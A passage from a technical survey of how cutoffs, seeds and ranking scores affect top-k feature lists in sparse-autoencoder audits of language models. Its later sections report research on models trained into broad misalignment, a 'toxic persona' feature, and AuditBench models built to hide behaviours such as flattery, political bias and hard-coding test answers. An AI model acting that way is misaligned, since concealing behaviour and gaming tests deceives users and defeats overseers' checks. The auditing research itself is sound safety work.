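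Song and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for TopK. If a TopK autoencoder reconstructed its data almost perfectly, and the data covered enough combinations of features, any two runs would learn the same dictionary apart from order and scale. Nobody can check the second condition on a real language model. On artificial data with 16 known features and a dictionary of the same size, TopK recovered the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for an L1 autoencoder.

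Dictionaries with more entries than true features behaved differently. With 160 entries and 80 true features, each dictionary matched the true features with a similarity of 0.95, but two dictionaries matched each other at only 0.77. The extra entries allowed each run to represent the same true feature in different, equally good ways. An auditor comparing two dictionaries will therefore find differences even though both can be right.

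Pooling features from several runs is another way to get a more stable dictionary. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* collected the features from several seeds, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. This dictionary reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. The method requires several training runs instead of one.

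### From whole dictionaries to top-k lists

These experiments compare whole dictionaries, whereas an audit compares only the top-ranked features. If an auditor trained a separate autoencoder for each of two models, the listed features might recur in the other dictionary at the same 30 percent rate as in the Llama dictionaries. On average, only six features on a top-20 list would then have a counterpart, so the expected overlap between the lists could not exceed 0.3, even if the two models were identical.

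The top of a ranking may be more stable than the list as a whole. Song and colleagues grouped matched pairs of features by how often they activate, and found that average similarity rose from 0.514 for the 127 rarest pairs to 0.964 for the 33 most frequent. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, stable features were active on 0.44 percent of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18 percent.

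But frequency is a poor predictor of whether any single feature is stable. Paulo and Belrose found the most frequent features in all nine dictionaries, yet many unmatched features were active more often than typical matched ones. When Lim and colleagues compared a stable feature with an unstable one, the stable feature was more frequent about 61 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. Crowding, a feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary, was a better predictor, at 82 percent. Six such statistics, all from a single training run, together reached 87 percent. More crowded features tended to be more stable, though Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite because they thought every run would be forced to find an isolated direction.

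A feature without a counterpart also doesn't imply a missing concept. The unstable features in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* seldom reappeared individually, but together they spanned nearly the same subspace in every run. The dictionaries seem to divide the same region of activation space differently. The unstable features also mattered less than the stable ones, since hiding them barely affected how well the autoencoder rebuilt activations, even when the experimenters hid four times as many to make up for their lower frequency.

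If an auditor reads both models through one dictionary, the features match by construction and the 0.3 ceiling disappears, but the contents of the lists still depend on the seed. A concept that one dictionary captures in a single high-ranking feature may be spread over several lower-ranking features in one trained with a different seed, and may then miss the cutoff in both models.

### Active budgets and paraphrases

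A feature's score can also change while the model and dictionary stay the same, because a TopK autoencoder applies its own cutoff to every input. Huang and colleagues measured this with feature sensitivity, the probability that a feature active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it. They trained autoencoders on GPT-2 with every combination of three dictionary sizes and three active budgets, using three seeds for each combination. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and people checked that they kept the meaning.

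The budget mattered and the dictionary size hardly did. For rare features, which they define as active on 0.5 to 5 percent of inputs, the averages were:

| What varies | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active budget: 32, 64, 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Dictionary size: 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Over the same range of budgets, the largest dictionary's reconstruction error fell from 1.35 to 0.89. A developer who picks the budget by reconstruction error alone would therefore choose the setting with the least reliable rare features. Features active on at least half of all inputs were much steadier, with sensitivities between 0.956 and 0.998 in the main comparison.

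To explain the losses, Huang and colleagues computed each active feature's margin, which is its score minus the highest score that missed selection (the 129th, at a budget of 128). One feature ranked 128th, with a margin of 0.022, on a sentence that describes the band BIGBANG as a musical entity that "transcends language". It dropped to 155th on a paraphrase about a group that "surpasses language barriers".

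They then sorted all cases into eight equal groups by margin. Five of the groups show the pattern:

| Margin | Dropped out | Average rank on the original | Average rank on the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.156 | 94.1% | 120 | 156 |
| 0.337 to 0.561 | 83.0% | 88 | 120 |
| 0.561 to 0.875 | 67.7% | 72 | 99 |
| 1.31 to 2.10 | 20.3% | 41 | 57 |
| Above 4.47 | 0.6% | 10 | 13 |

A feature can drop out because other features push it out of the top 128, or because it ranks in the top 128 but has a score of zero or less, which the encoder sets to zero. Only the first is an effect of the ranking cutoff. Huang and colleagues don't report how many features dropped out for each reason, but the average ranks suggest that the second is common. In the third row, two thirds of the features dropped out although their average rank was 99, well within the budget of 128.

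The 94.1 percent figure may also be somewhat too high. The eight groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of the 295 text pairs in the full collection, so they seem to include selected features with scores of zero or less, which were never active.

Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in a Gemma Scope autoencoder in which each feature has its own learned threshold, so features do not compete for places. Dropout fell from 61.8 percent for features nearest their thresholds to 1.5 percent for those farthest away. Any rule that turns a graded score into active or inactive will be unreliable near its cutoff, because noise can move a score across it, just as noise often reverses the order of two close scores.

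*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested whether features respond to new texts that a language model wrote to resemble those that activate them. Of 1,347 features with clear interpretations, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts. Human judges rated 79 percent of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 percent for other real examples, so the failures were mostly due to the features rather than the texts. The paper also found that average sensitivity declines in larger dictionaries, which appears to conflict with the flat second row of the earlier table. But its dictionaries had up to a million features, far more than the 12,288 that Huang and colleagues tested in that design. When Huang and colleagues went from 16,384 to 65,536 features on Gemma 2 9B with the budget fixed at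 64, rare-feature sensitivity fell slightly, from 0.672 to 0.647.

Training can recover some of the lost sensitivity. Huang and colleagues added a training penalty that applies when a feature active on the original text falls behind competing features on the paraphrase. On new texts, rare-feature sensitivity rose from 0.467 to 0.555 with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. Forcing a wider gap at the cutoff instead lowered sensitivity and quadrupled the reconstruction error.

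The paraphrase results apply to pairs of models only by analogy, because the experiments vary the input and keep the model fixed, whereas an audit usually gives two models the same input. Like paraphrasing, fine-tuning shifts activations, so features with small margins could plausibly drop out of one model's top-k list even if the underlying concept is intact. How many drop out depends on the size and direction of the shift, which the paraphrase experiments can't measure.

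The effect on a feature list also depends on the ranking score. A feature that drops out on one prompt may become active on another, so its frequency over many prompts can stay about the same. Mean activation is affected even less, because a feature that barely clears the boundary usually has a low activation and adds little to the mean. The risk is greatest for lists based on a few prompts, for rare features, and for scores that count every activation equally.

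### False differences from the L1 penalty

Crosscoders use the same features for both models, which avoids false differences from mismatches between two separate dictionaries, but their sparsity loss can create another kind of false difference. Minder and colleagues showed this on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using the scale from 0 to 1 on which features above 0.9 appear to belong only to the chat model.

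With an L1 penalty, a crosscoder pays for each active feature in proportion to

f · (‖v_base‖ + ‖v_chat‖)

where f is the feature's value and the other two terms are the lengths of its directions in the two models. This can make a shared concept look exclusive in two ways. If the concept contributes only a little to the base model, the penalty saved by shrinking its base direction to zero can outweigh the loss in accuracy. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. In the other case, latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared feature into a base-only copy and a chat-only copy. The shared feature costs f‖v_base‖ + f‖v_chat‖, and the two copies together cost exactly the same, so the penalty gives no reason to prefer the correct description.

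BatchTopK counts active features instead of adding up lengths. Splitting one shared feature into two copies is therefore wasteful, because the copies take up two places in the budget instead of one. BatchTopK also puts no direct pressure on a direction to shrink while it still helps.

To test whether a feature was really exclusive to the chat model, Minder and colleagues found the scaling factor that made it best fit the base model's activations, did the same for the chat model, and divided the first factor by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. They counted a feature as falsely exclusive if the ratio was above 0.6.

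| Models compared | False among apparent new features, L1 | The same, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 2,132 of 3,176 (67%) | 1 of 134 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 1,210 of 2,442 (50%) | 13 of 97 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,071 of 1,844 (58%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 235 of 246 (96%) | none found |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after further training | 58 of 59 (98%) | none found |

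A hard cutoff inside the autoencoder removed most of the false differences, and its advantage also held when the lists were the same length. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 highest-scoring features from each Gemma crosscoder, and the BatchTopK list contained more truly chat-specific features at every threshold they tried.

To test whether the ranking identifies features that affect behavior, they added the contributions of the higher-ranked half of those 3,176 features to the base model's activations and passed the result through the rest of the chat model. With BatchTopK, this closed 50 percent of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first few tokens of a response, while adding the lower-ranked half closed 6 percent. With L1, the higher-ranked half did no better than the lower. An auditor who keeps the top k features of the L1 ranking therefore gets a poor list for any k,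 because the score used to rank them is faulty.

Later work, such as *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), has followed this advice and uses BatchTopK for the same reason. But BatchTopK has the opposite bias, towards shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is selected over a feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one model and not at all in the other, because the shared feature's total reduction is 1.2. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) traces a similar preference to the joint objective, which favours features that reduce the error in both models at once. When Minder and colleagues selected features separately for each model, they found more chat-only features but also more of the decoupled copies, and the number of real chat-only features didn't grow.

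The two empty cells in the table are therefore weak evidence that training added nothing new. In the medical comparison, no BatchTopK feature scored above 0.9, yet 13 features had a ratio below 0.2 and 158 had a ratio below 0.6. Reporting only the count above 0.9 makes the two models falsely appear to have the same features, much as a short top-k list does.

### Dense features at the top of the ranking

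The earlier examples of false agreement assumed that a block of generic features is at the top of every model's list. Dense features, which are active on a large share of all text, are the natural candidates. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether these features are accidents of training by removing the directions they occupy from the activations and training a new autoencoder on what was left. Few new dense features emerged, which suggests that dense features reflect something in the model itself. Some track the position in the text or the part of speech, and others regulate how certain the model is about the next token.

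The ranking score determines whether frequently active features fill the top of a list. In a sample of a million activation vectors, 24 of the 12,288 features in Huang and colleagues' largest GPT-2 dictionary were active on at least 50 percent of the vectors, and another 511 were active on between 5 and 50 percent. If an auditor ranked that dictionary by frequency on similar text, the top 20 features would all come from those 24.

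Ranking features by the share of prompts that activate them at least once would be even less selective. If a feature is active on 5 percent of tokens, and its activations are independent across tokens, it has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent, chance of activating at least once in a 100-token prompt. More than 500 features would then be tied or nearly tied at the top. Real activations come in clusters, so the number of such features is probably lower, but it could still be far larger than a typical k.

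It is less clear whether dense features fill the top of a list ranked by mean activation. Specialised features that are strong on a few tokens can compete with them, especially if the prompts all concern the specialised features' subject. Sun and colleagues studied what dense features do, but didn't count how many appear in an audit's list. Dense features that do reach the top are likely to be shared, because the most frequent features matched best across seeds and common features almost always survived paraphrasing.

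Ranking features by the difference between two models can still favour frequent features. Minder and colleagues found that features specific to one model tend to be active more often than shared ones. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares two different architectures instead of a base model and its fine-tuned version. It reports the same pattern for one model, but the features specific to the other tended to be active less often than shared ones.

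About 40 percent of the chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. An auditor who discarded these features as formatting could miss an important difference between the models. When Minder and colleagues replaced the base model's activations with the chat model's at those markers alone, the predictions came at least as close to the chat model's as when they added the most chat-specific half of the features.

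## Studies that vary the cutoff or the ranking score

An auditor can test how much a comparison depends on the cutoff by keeping the rankings fixed and changing k. Researchers have done this for input attribution, an older branch of interpretability that ranks the inputs to a single prediction instead of a model's internal features. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, an attribution method scores how much each fact about the applicant, such as income or age, contributed to the decision. Different methods often rank the same facts differently.

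### Cutoffs in input attribution

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists about conflicts between explanation methods, which 21 of them had encountered. Participants typically looked at only the top 5 to 10 inputs. All but one thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable, so they checked whether the lists had the same inputs, in the same order and with the same signs.

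Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures, four of which use a cutoff. Feature agreement is the overlap at k, computed on inputs instead of internal features. Rank agreement counts an input only if it has the same rank on both lists. Stricter versions of these two measures also require the same sign. The remaining two measures, a rank correlation and the share of pairs in the same order, don't need a cutoff.

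They then compared six attribution methods on several models and datasets. One dataset, COMPAS, describes 4,937 criminal defendants by seven facts each. On it, rank agreement fell as k grew. Feature agreement has to end at 1, because at k = 7 both lists contain every input. The chance levels of the two measures also behave differently:

| Cutoff k, out of 7 inputs | Feature agreement by chance | Lowest possible feature agreement | Rank agreement by chance |
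|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 |

Two random orderings of n inputs put the same input in a given place with probability 1/n, so chance rank agreement is the same at every cutoff. The fall in rank agreement that Krishna and colleagues observed as k increased therefore comes from the methods, which agreed more often about the first places than about later ones. Their feature agreement results are harder to interpret because their main comparison on COMPAS used k = 5, where any two methods must share at least three of their top five inputs.

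Chance also complicates comparisons between datasets. Rank agreement was lower on German Credit, which has 20 inputs, than on COMPAS, which has seven, even when k covered the same percentage of the inputs. Krishna and colleagues suggest that methods are less likely to produce consistent explanations when there are more inputs to order. But random rankings would also show part of that gap, since their rank agreement is 0.14 with seven inputs and 0.05 with 20.

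The cutoff had little effect on which methods looked most alike. Two pairs of gradient-based methods agreed strongly at every k, on every measure and for every model, while four other pairs consistently disagreed. This is some evidence that a conclusion can stay the same when the cutoff changes, although there is much less scope for a reversal with seven inputs than with a dictionary of thousands of features.

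In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of explanations that included all seven inputs. Feature agreement was therefore 1 in every case, yet in 68 percent of responses, people judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. This shows that two lists of the same features can look very different to the people who use them. It doesn't estimate how often methods disagree in practice, because the researchers deliberately chose a mix of pairs.

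*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) later used the same measures in work on training models whose explanations agree, and *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) applied them to models that summarise text.

### A different cutoff for each example

A fixed k is awkward for text because a 12-word sentence has far fewer inputs to rank than a 100-word one. For news articles, Krishna and colleagues set k to 11, a quarter of the average text length, which implies an average of about 44 words. Two of the gradient-based methods had a feature agreement of 0.61. The agreement expected by chance is 0.25 for a text of average length and 0.5 for one half as long. *Let's Agree to Disagree* starts at k = 2 and allows larger values depending on article length.

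Setting k to a fixed share of each text's length keeps the chance level constant, but it can still fill the list with words that hardly matter. Suppose two methods agree on the three words that drive a prediction and rank all other words at random. Their expected overlap depends on how the auditor chooses k:

| Text length | k = 11 | k = a quarter of the length | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 words | 0.92 | 1 | 1 |
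| 44 words | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 100 words | 0.33 | 0.32 | 1 |

The methods agree about exactly the same thing in each row, but a cutoff of 11 makes them look nearly identical on the short text and mostly different on the long one. Ending each list where its scores drop most sharply would give k = 3 in every row. But noise can move the sharpest drop, and it may fall in different places for two methods. The auditor then needs a measure that can compare lists of different lengths, such as the one by Nogueira and colleagues. An auditor who has seen both lists could also choose the k that supports a preferred conclusion, unless the rule for setting it is fixed in advance.

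The same approach could keep weak features off a feature list when only a few features respond clearly to the prompts. It would not help when scores decline smoothly, because the list then has no natural cutoff.

Overlap also penalises small shifts, whatever the cutoff. If two methods highlight 10 by 10 blocks of pixels in an image, and one block is a single pixel to the right of the other, the lists share 90 of their 100 pixels. If the methods highlight a vertical line 100 pixels long and one pixel wide, the same shift leaves the lists with no pixels in common. A viewer would consider the two explanations nearly the same in both cases.

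Krishna and colleagues consider top-k lists of single pixels meaningless for this reason, and for two of their methods they ranked larger image regions instead. Those two methods had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90. Two other methods, compared pixel by pixel, had a rank correlation of 0.001. The two comparisons differ in methods as well as unit size, so they don't show how much of the gap is due to unit size. Large dictionaries of internal features pose a similar problem when they split one concept among several near-duplicates.

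### Different ranking scores for the same features

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, kept the cutoff at 100 and changed the ranking score. They were looking for features that respond to reasoning, so they compared 1,000 passages of step-by-step reasoning with 1,000 passages of ordinary web text. Each passage was at most 64 tokens long, and they recorded each feature's maximum activation on it. They ranked features by three scores:

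- **Cohen's d** is the difference between a feature's mean on the two kinds of text, divided by their pooled standard deviation.
- **ROC-AUC** is the probability that a random reasoning passage activates the feature more strongly than a random ordinary one.
- **The frequency ratio** is the share of reasoning passages that activate the feature, divided by the share of ordinary ones, with 0.01 added to both shares.

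These scores can rank features differently. A feature that activates on 10 percent of reasoning passages and no ordinary ones has a frequency ratio of 11, but its ROC-AUC is only 0.55 if ties count as half, because most pairs of passages tie at zero. A feature that activates equally strongly on all reasoning passages and half of the ordinary ones has a frequency ratio of about 2, but its ROC-AUC is 0.75.

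In practice the lists were similar. For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, read through a dictionary of 16,384 features, the top-100 lists compared as follows:

| Scores compared | Jaccard similarity | Features shared, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's d and ROC-AUC | 0.82 | 90 |
| Cohen's d and frequency ratio | 0.74 | 85 |
| ROC-AUC and frequency ratio | 0.75 | 86 |

All three lists contained the same 80 features, but part of this agreement comes from a filter that Ma and colleagues applied before ranking. They kept only features with a Cohen's d of at least 0.3, a ROC-AUC of at least 0.6 and a statistically significant difference between the two kinds of text. This removes the features on which the scores disagree most, such as the first one in the example.

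The filter also shrinks the candidate pool, which raises the overlap expected by chance. In one of their tests on another model, Gemma 2 9B, the list had only 78 features instead of 100, presumably because no others passed the filter. If so, every ranking score would select the same 78 features.

The choice of score made little difference to the main conclusion, that most of these features respond to particular words rather than to reasoning. When the researchers inserted a few of a feature's most activating tokens into ordinary text, 90 of the 100 features chosen by Cohen's d responded, compared with 95 for ROC-AUC and 96 for the frequency ratio. The score mattered more for an auditor looking for real reasoning features, because the only remaining candidates were the features that did not respond, which numbered ten, five and four respectively. Further tests ruled out all ten from the Cohen's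 d list and all five from the ROC-AUC list.

Changing the text altered the top-100 list far more than changing the score did. Ma and colleagues repeated the ranking with a second collection of reasoning passages, which covered general questions instead of difficult mathematics. Across six combinations of model and layer, the two top-100 lists shared between 11 and 32 features, a Jaccard similarity of 0.06 to 0.19. For the layer in the table above, they shared 16. Each pair of lists came from the same model, dictionary, score and cutoff, so an auditor who ran two models on different prompts could find this little overlap even if the models were identical.

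Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, varied a cutoff and measured its effect on classification, not agreement. They kept the 20 strongest features at each token, the 50 strongest, or all of them, and added up the activations over the text. They trained simple classifiers on these totals to detect harmful prompts, toxic language and attempts to get around a model's safety training.

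Gallifant and colleagues' classifiers generally did better with 50 features per token than with 20. The autoencoders activated about 100 features per token, so a cutoff of 20 discarded roughly four fifths of them. Keeping all the features, and recording only whether each one's total activation exceeded a threshold, worked about as well as the best cutoff. These results suggest that some features below the top 20 help to identify harmful text. They don't show how the overlap between two models would change with the cutoff, because classifiers can perform equally well with quite different sets of features.

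### Neighbourhood size in comparisons of models

Researchers also use top-k lists to compare models without a dictionary. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent data more similarly as they become more capable, even if one learned from images and another from text. To test this, researchers commonly run the same n inputs through two models. For each input, they find the k other inputs with the most similar activations in each model and count how many of these neighbours the models share. The average over all inputs is an overlap at k for lists of inputs instead of features.

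*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that two unrelated models have an expected overlap of k/(n − 1), since each input has n − 1 possible neighbours. With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.01 at k = 10 and 0.10 at k = 100. Kuncheva's correction would therefore reduce both an overlap of 0.20 at k = 10 and an overlap of 0.27 at k = 100 to 0.19.

They also developed a correction that works for any similarity measure. It shuffles the inputs of one model, so that a picture of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bridge, and recomputes the similarity. In their tests on artificial data, they did this 200 times and took the 191st lowest of the 201 values, including the real one, as a threshold τ. The corrected score is

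(observed similarity − τ) / (1 − τ)

or 0 if the observed similarity is below τ. It resembles Kuncheva's index but subtracts a value near the top of the chance range instead of the average, so unrelated models usually score exactly 0.

The correction changed the evidence for the hypothesis. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with captions. Centered kernel alignment, a popular measure, compares the overall geometry of the two sets of activations. Its correlation with the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction. The correlation for neighbour overlap at k = 10 stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them. This resembles two feature rankings with the same order but different scores.

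Much of the false similarity came from searching for the best match. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest value. That value tends to rise with the number of layers, even for random data, so Gröger and colleagues repeat the whole search after each shuffle. Auditors face the same problem if they try several layers and report the highest overlap. With lists of 50 from a pool of 200, two random lists share 12.5 features on average, but the highest overlap among 20 independent comparisons would average about 17.5.

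The shuffle doesn't work for feature lists because reordering the prompts leaves each feature's mean activation, and therefore the ranking, unchanged. Shuffling the feature labels instead would only reproduce the chance level of k/n, which is too low when generic features rank at the top of every list.

In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) compared 30 sets of activations from text, image and multimodal models on samples of 1,000 captioned images. They mainly used a neighbourhood size of k = 10, and repeated their experiments with k = 100 and several other measures. In one experiment, they subtracted each model's average activation from all its activations and rescaled the results to equal length. This raised the neighbourhood overlap for every pair of models at k = 10, and they report the same trend for the other measures.

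A tenfold change in the cutoff therefore did not reverse the effect of this adjustment. However, the experiment compares two treatments of the same pair of models, and auditors face the harder question of whether one pair is more similar than another. Removing a distortion shared by all inputs could plausibly improve agreement at every cutoff, but when comparing two pairs of models, which pair agrees more can depend on the cutoff.

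Bangachev and colleagues also trained TopK autoencoders on the activations and removed features active on more than 10 percent of inputs, which would include generic features. At k = 10, most pairs of models shared more neighbours when closeness was measured by the remaining features instead of the original activations, especially if one model processed images and the other text. When the researchers matched features between models, the similarity was thousands of standard deviations above that of shuffled data. With 16,384 features, that rules out chance but gives little indication of how similar the models are.

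Their results also depended on the inputs. They compared language models with text-embedding models, which turn text into vectors for search, on groups of 500 English words ordered by frequency. The models shared more neighbours for common words than for rare ones, even when the comparison included only words that form a single token. A comparison based on everyday vocabulary could therefore overstate how well two models agree about specialised or unusual language.

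### The missing test on feature audits

No published study appears to have varied k in an audit comparing two models' feature lists and reported how the verdict changed. We therefore don't know how often changing the cutoff would reverse such a verdict, or whether the cutoffs auditors commonly use are too low.

The experiment would take fairly little compute. Researchers could apply one dictionary to a base model and several fine-tuned versions, score every feature once, and calculate the overlap at every cutoff from ten to several thousand. They would have to repeat this on different samples of prompts to distinguish real reversals from noise, and with more than one dictionary to check that the result does not depend on the seed. At least one model should also have a known change, such as a behaviour they trained into it. Otherwise, they could show that the result depends on k but not which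 cutoff gives the right answer.

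## Published audits and the cutoffs they used

Published audits rarely test their own cutoffs, but some report where the important features ranked. Readers can use those ranks to work out what a shorter list would have missed.

### Ranking features by change, then testing them

Wang and colleagues wanted to explain why GPT-4o turned broadly malicious after training on narrow bad advice. They fine-tuned it separately on nine datasets, eight of obviously wrong advice and one of insecure code. They measured how much the mean activation of each of the 2.1 million features in their dictionary rose on 44 test prompts, and averaged the increase over the nine models. They kept the 1,000 features with the largest average increase.

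The researchers then applied two more cutoffs. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features at one fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers. For each of these, they looked for the highest strength that left no more than 10 percent of answers incoherent, then kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Several of the others track sarcasm.

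The ten features are numbered by rank, so their ranks are public: 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573. A cutoff of 5 would have missed all ten, a cutoff of 20 would have kept only the toxic persona, and a cutoff of 100 would have kept four. The last of the ten is well within the cutoff of 1,000. If the six features past rank 100 were equally likely to fall anywhere up to rank 1,000, the chance of all six appearing by rank 573 would be only about 2 percent. Strong features therefore seem to become rarer further down the list, and there are probably few past rank 1,000.

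That holds only for this set of prompts. An auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong with a model has no test prompts that reveal the problem, so Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking with 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset. The toxic persona feature fell from 10th to 58th place, and two of the ten features dropped out of the top 1,000.

| Cutoff k | Of the ten, kept with test prompts | Kept with training examples | Kept with both |
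|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 300 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 8 | 8 |

The two rankings agree completely on these ten features at a cutoff of 100 but not at 50 or 300, although the models and the dictionary are the same. The comparison favours the ranking based on test prompts, because Wang and colleagues chose the ten features from that ranking, and it leaves out the other 990 features on the list.

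The paper's main conclusion, that the toxic persona feature controls misalignment, would hold at any cutoff of 10 or more. The researchers tested it by steering with that feature alone. The feature's change in activation also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one, and its activation rose when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, before the model's answers showed any misalignment. None of these tests uses a feature list. The claim to have found the ten strongest features depends on all three cutoffs.

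Their comparison of fine-tuned models also depends on the cutoffs, though less directly. They compared models by how active the ten features were, and found that training on subtly wrong advice strengthened a feature for understatement, while training on obviously wrong advice strengthened two for sarcasm. But they ranked features by an average over models trained on obvious errors and insecure code, so a feature that only subtle errors strengthen could have missed the list and been left out of the comparison.

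*Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) also used a cutoff of 1,000. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, on neutral descriptions of threatening pictures, and examined the features that rose most. Because dictionaries differ in size, 1,000 features are 0.05 percent of the GPT-4o dictionary but 0.8 percent of one with 131,072 features.

### Does a higher rank mean a stronger effect?

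A short list is safer if the most important features rank highest. Wang and colleagues seem to list their ten features in order of steering strength. If so, the correlation between that order and the activation ranks is 0.77, and a cutoff of 100 would have kept the four strongest.

Vetter and colleagues repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters but found no correlation across the models between a feature's rank and its effect. From their lists of the 200 largest increases and decreases in each field of advice, they chose 126 candidates by label across the four models, and 25 of these caused misalignment when steered. Without that correlation, a shorter list would drop strong features as well as weak ones, and there is little reason to expect the strong ones to stop at rank 200.

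Much of the selection depended on the features' labels. Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 random features from the same top-200 lists in three of the models. The highest rate of misaligned answers that a random feature produced while the model stayed coherent averaged 0.2 percent or less, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 percent for features chosen by label. Three of the four causal features in Llama had also appeared in an earlier study that used a different selection method.

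In another experiment, Vetter and colleagues took 23 of the causal features, found the 1,000 web documents that activated each one most, and fine-tuned the model on those documents to see whether the feature would grow stronger. It did in 21 of the 23 cases (91 percent), but it ranked among the top 200 increases in only eight (35 percent). An auditor who read only the top-200 lists would therefore have missed 13 of the 21 increases.

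Vetter and colleagues also conclude that misalignment training strengthens features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay in all four models. Since each model has its own dictionary, they compare categories of labels instead of individual features, and a longer list is more likely to include every category. Suppose 2 percent of the features in each model's pool would be labeled "sarcasm", and training had no particular effect on them. A random list of 200 features would have a 98 percent chance of including at least one of them, and the chance that all four models' lists did would be 93 percent. With lists of 20, the chance for all four would be only about 1 percent.

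A category's presence on all four lists is weak evidence by itself. Stronger evidence would be that the category is more common on the lists than in the rest of the dictionary. The lists of decreases help because they are the same length but feature different categories, such as refusal and empathetic language. The steering results also support the conclusion, and they don't depend on how often a label appears.

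Vetter and colleagues saw these categories most clearly in the middle layers they analysed. Generic features for prompt structure dominated the lists from early layers, and features for output structure dominated those from later layers. A cutoff of 200 may therefore include the relevant features in one layer but miss them in another, where generic features rank higher.

### A cutoff at every token

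*AuditBench* (February 2026) tests auditing tools on models with known hidden behaviours. Its researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to admit it. An AI agent questions a model through a chat interface, usually with one extra tool, then makes ten guesses about the behaviour. It succeeds if any guess is right.

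The sparse autoencoder tool runs the model on 50 fixed prompts and reads one layer through a public dictionary. It keeps the 50 strongest features at each token position. A language model then removes the low-level features and scores how well the remaining ones at each position fit a common theme. The tool drops positions that score below 0.4.

The researchers chose 0.4 after trying eleven thresholds from 0 to 1 on 12 of the models. For each threshold, another language model judged whether the remaining features gave strong evidence of the hidden behaviour. Lower thresholds let in too much noise, and higher ones removed too many positions. They ran similar tests for the settings of two other tools but reported no such test for the cutoff of 50.

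The tool applies the cutoff before the filters. If the filter then removes 40 of the top 50 features at a token because they track syntax, the agent sees at most ten and misses a relevant feature ranked 51st. Filtering first and then keeping 50 would include it. The tool also ranks features by their activation in the audited model, not by the change from the original Llama, so features that are equally strong in both models can take up places in the top 50.

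Agents identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs with the chat interface alone. The best tool, which has the model continue many different pieces of text, raised this to 58.0 percent. The autoencoder tool helped little on any type of model.

The researchers highlight one case where the tool did help, involving a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. Agents identified the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with the tool and 1 of 16 without it. If the tool made no difference, a gap this large would arise only about 1.5 percent of the time, but the researchers picked this example from several hundred combinations of model and tool. The model was also one of the 12 they used to choose the threshold, and agents using three other tools identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

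A longer list would not always have helped. One model writes code that returns the expected answers to test cases instead of solving the problem. The tool found a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking generic coding questions. It is unknown whether the cutoff explains other failures, so the finding that the tool helps little is established only for this combination of list length, filters and agent.

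### Ranks reported in place of a cutoff

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (July 2026) reports the rank of the right feature, so readers can apply their own cutoff. Its atlas is a dictionary of 65,536 features trained on four models at once. To audit a fifth model, the researchers fit a linear map from the atlas's features to that model's activations, then train a second, smaller dictionary on what the map fails to reproduce. This second dictionary should mostly exclude features that the new model shares with the other four, leaving fewer generic features to take up the top ranks.

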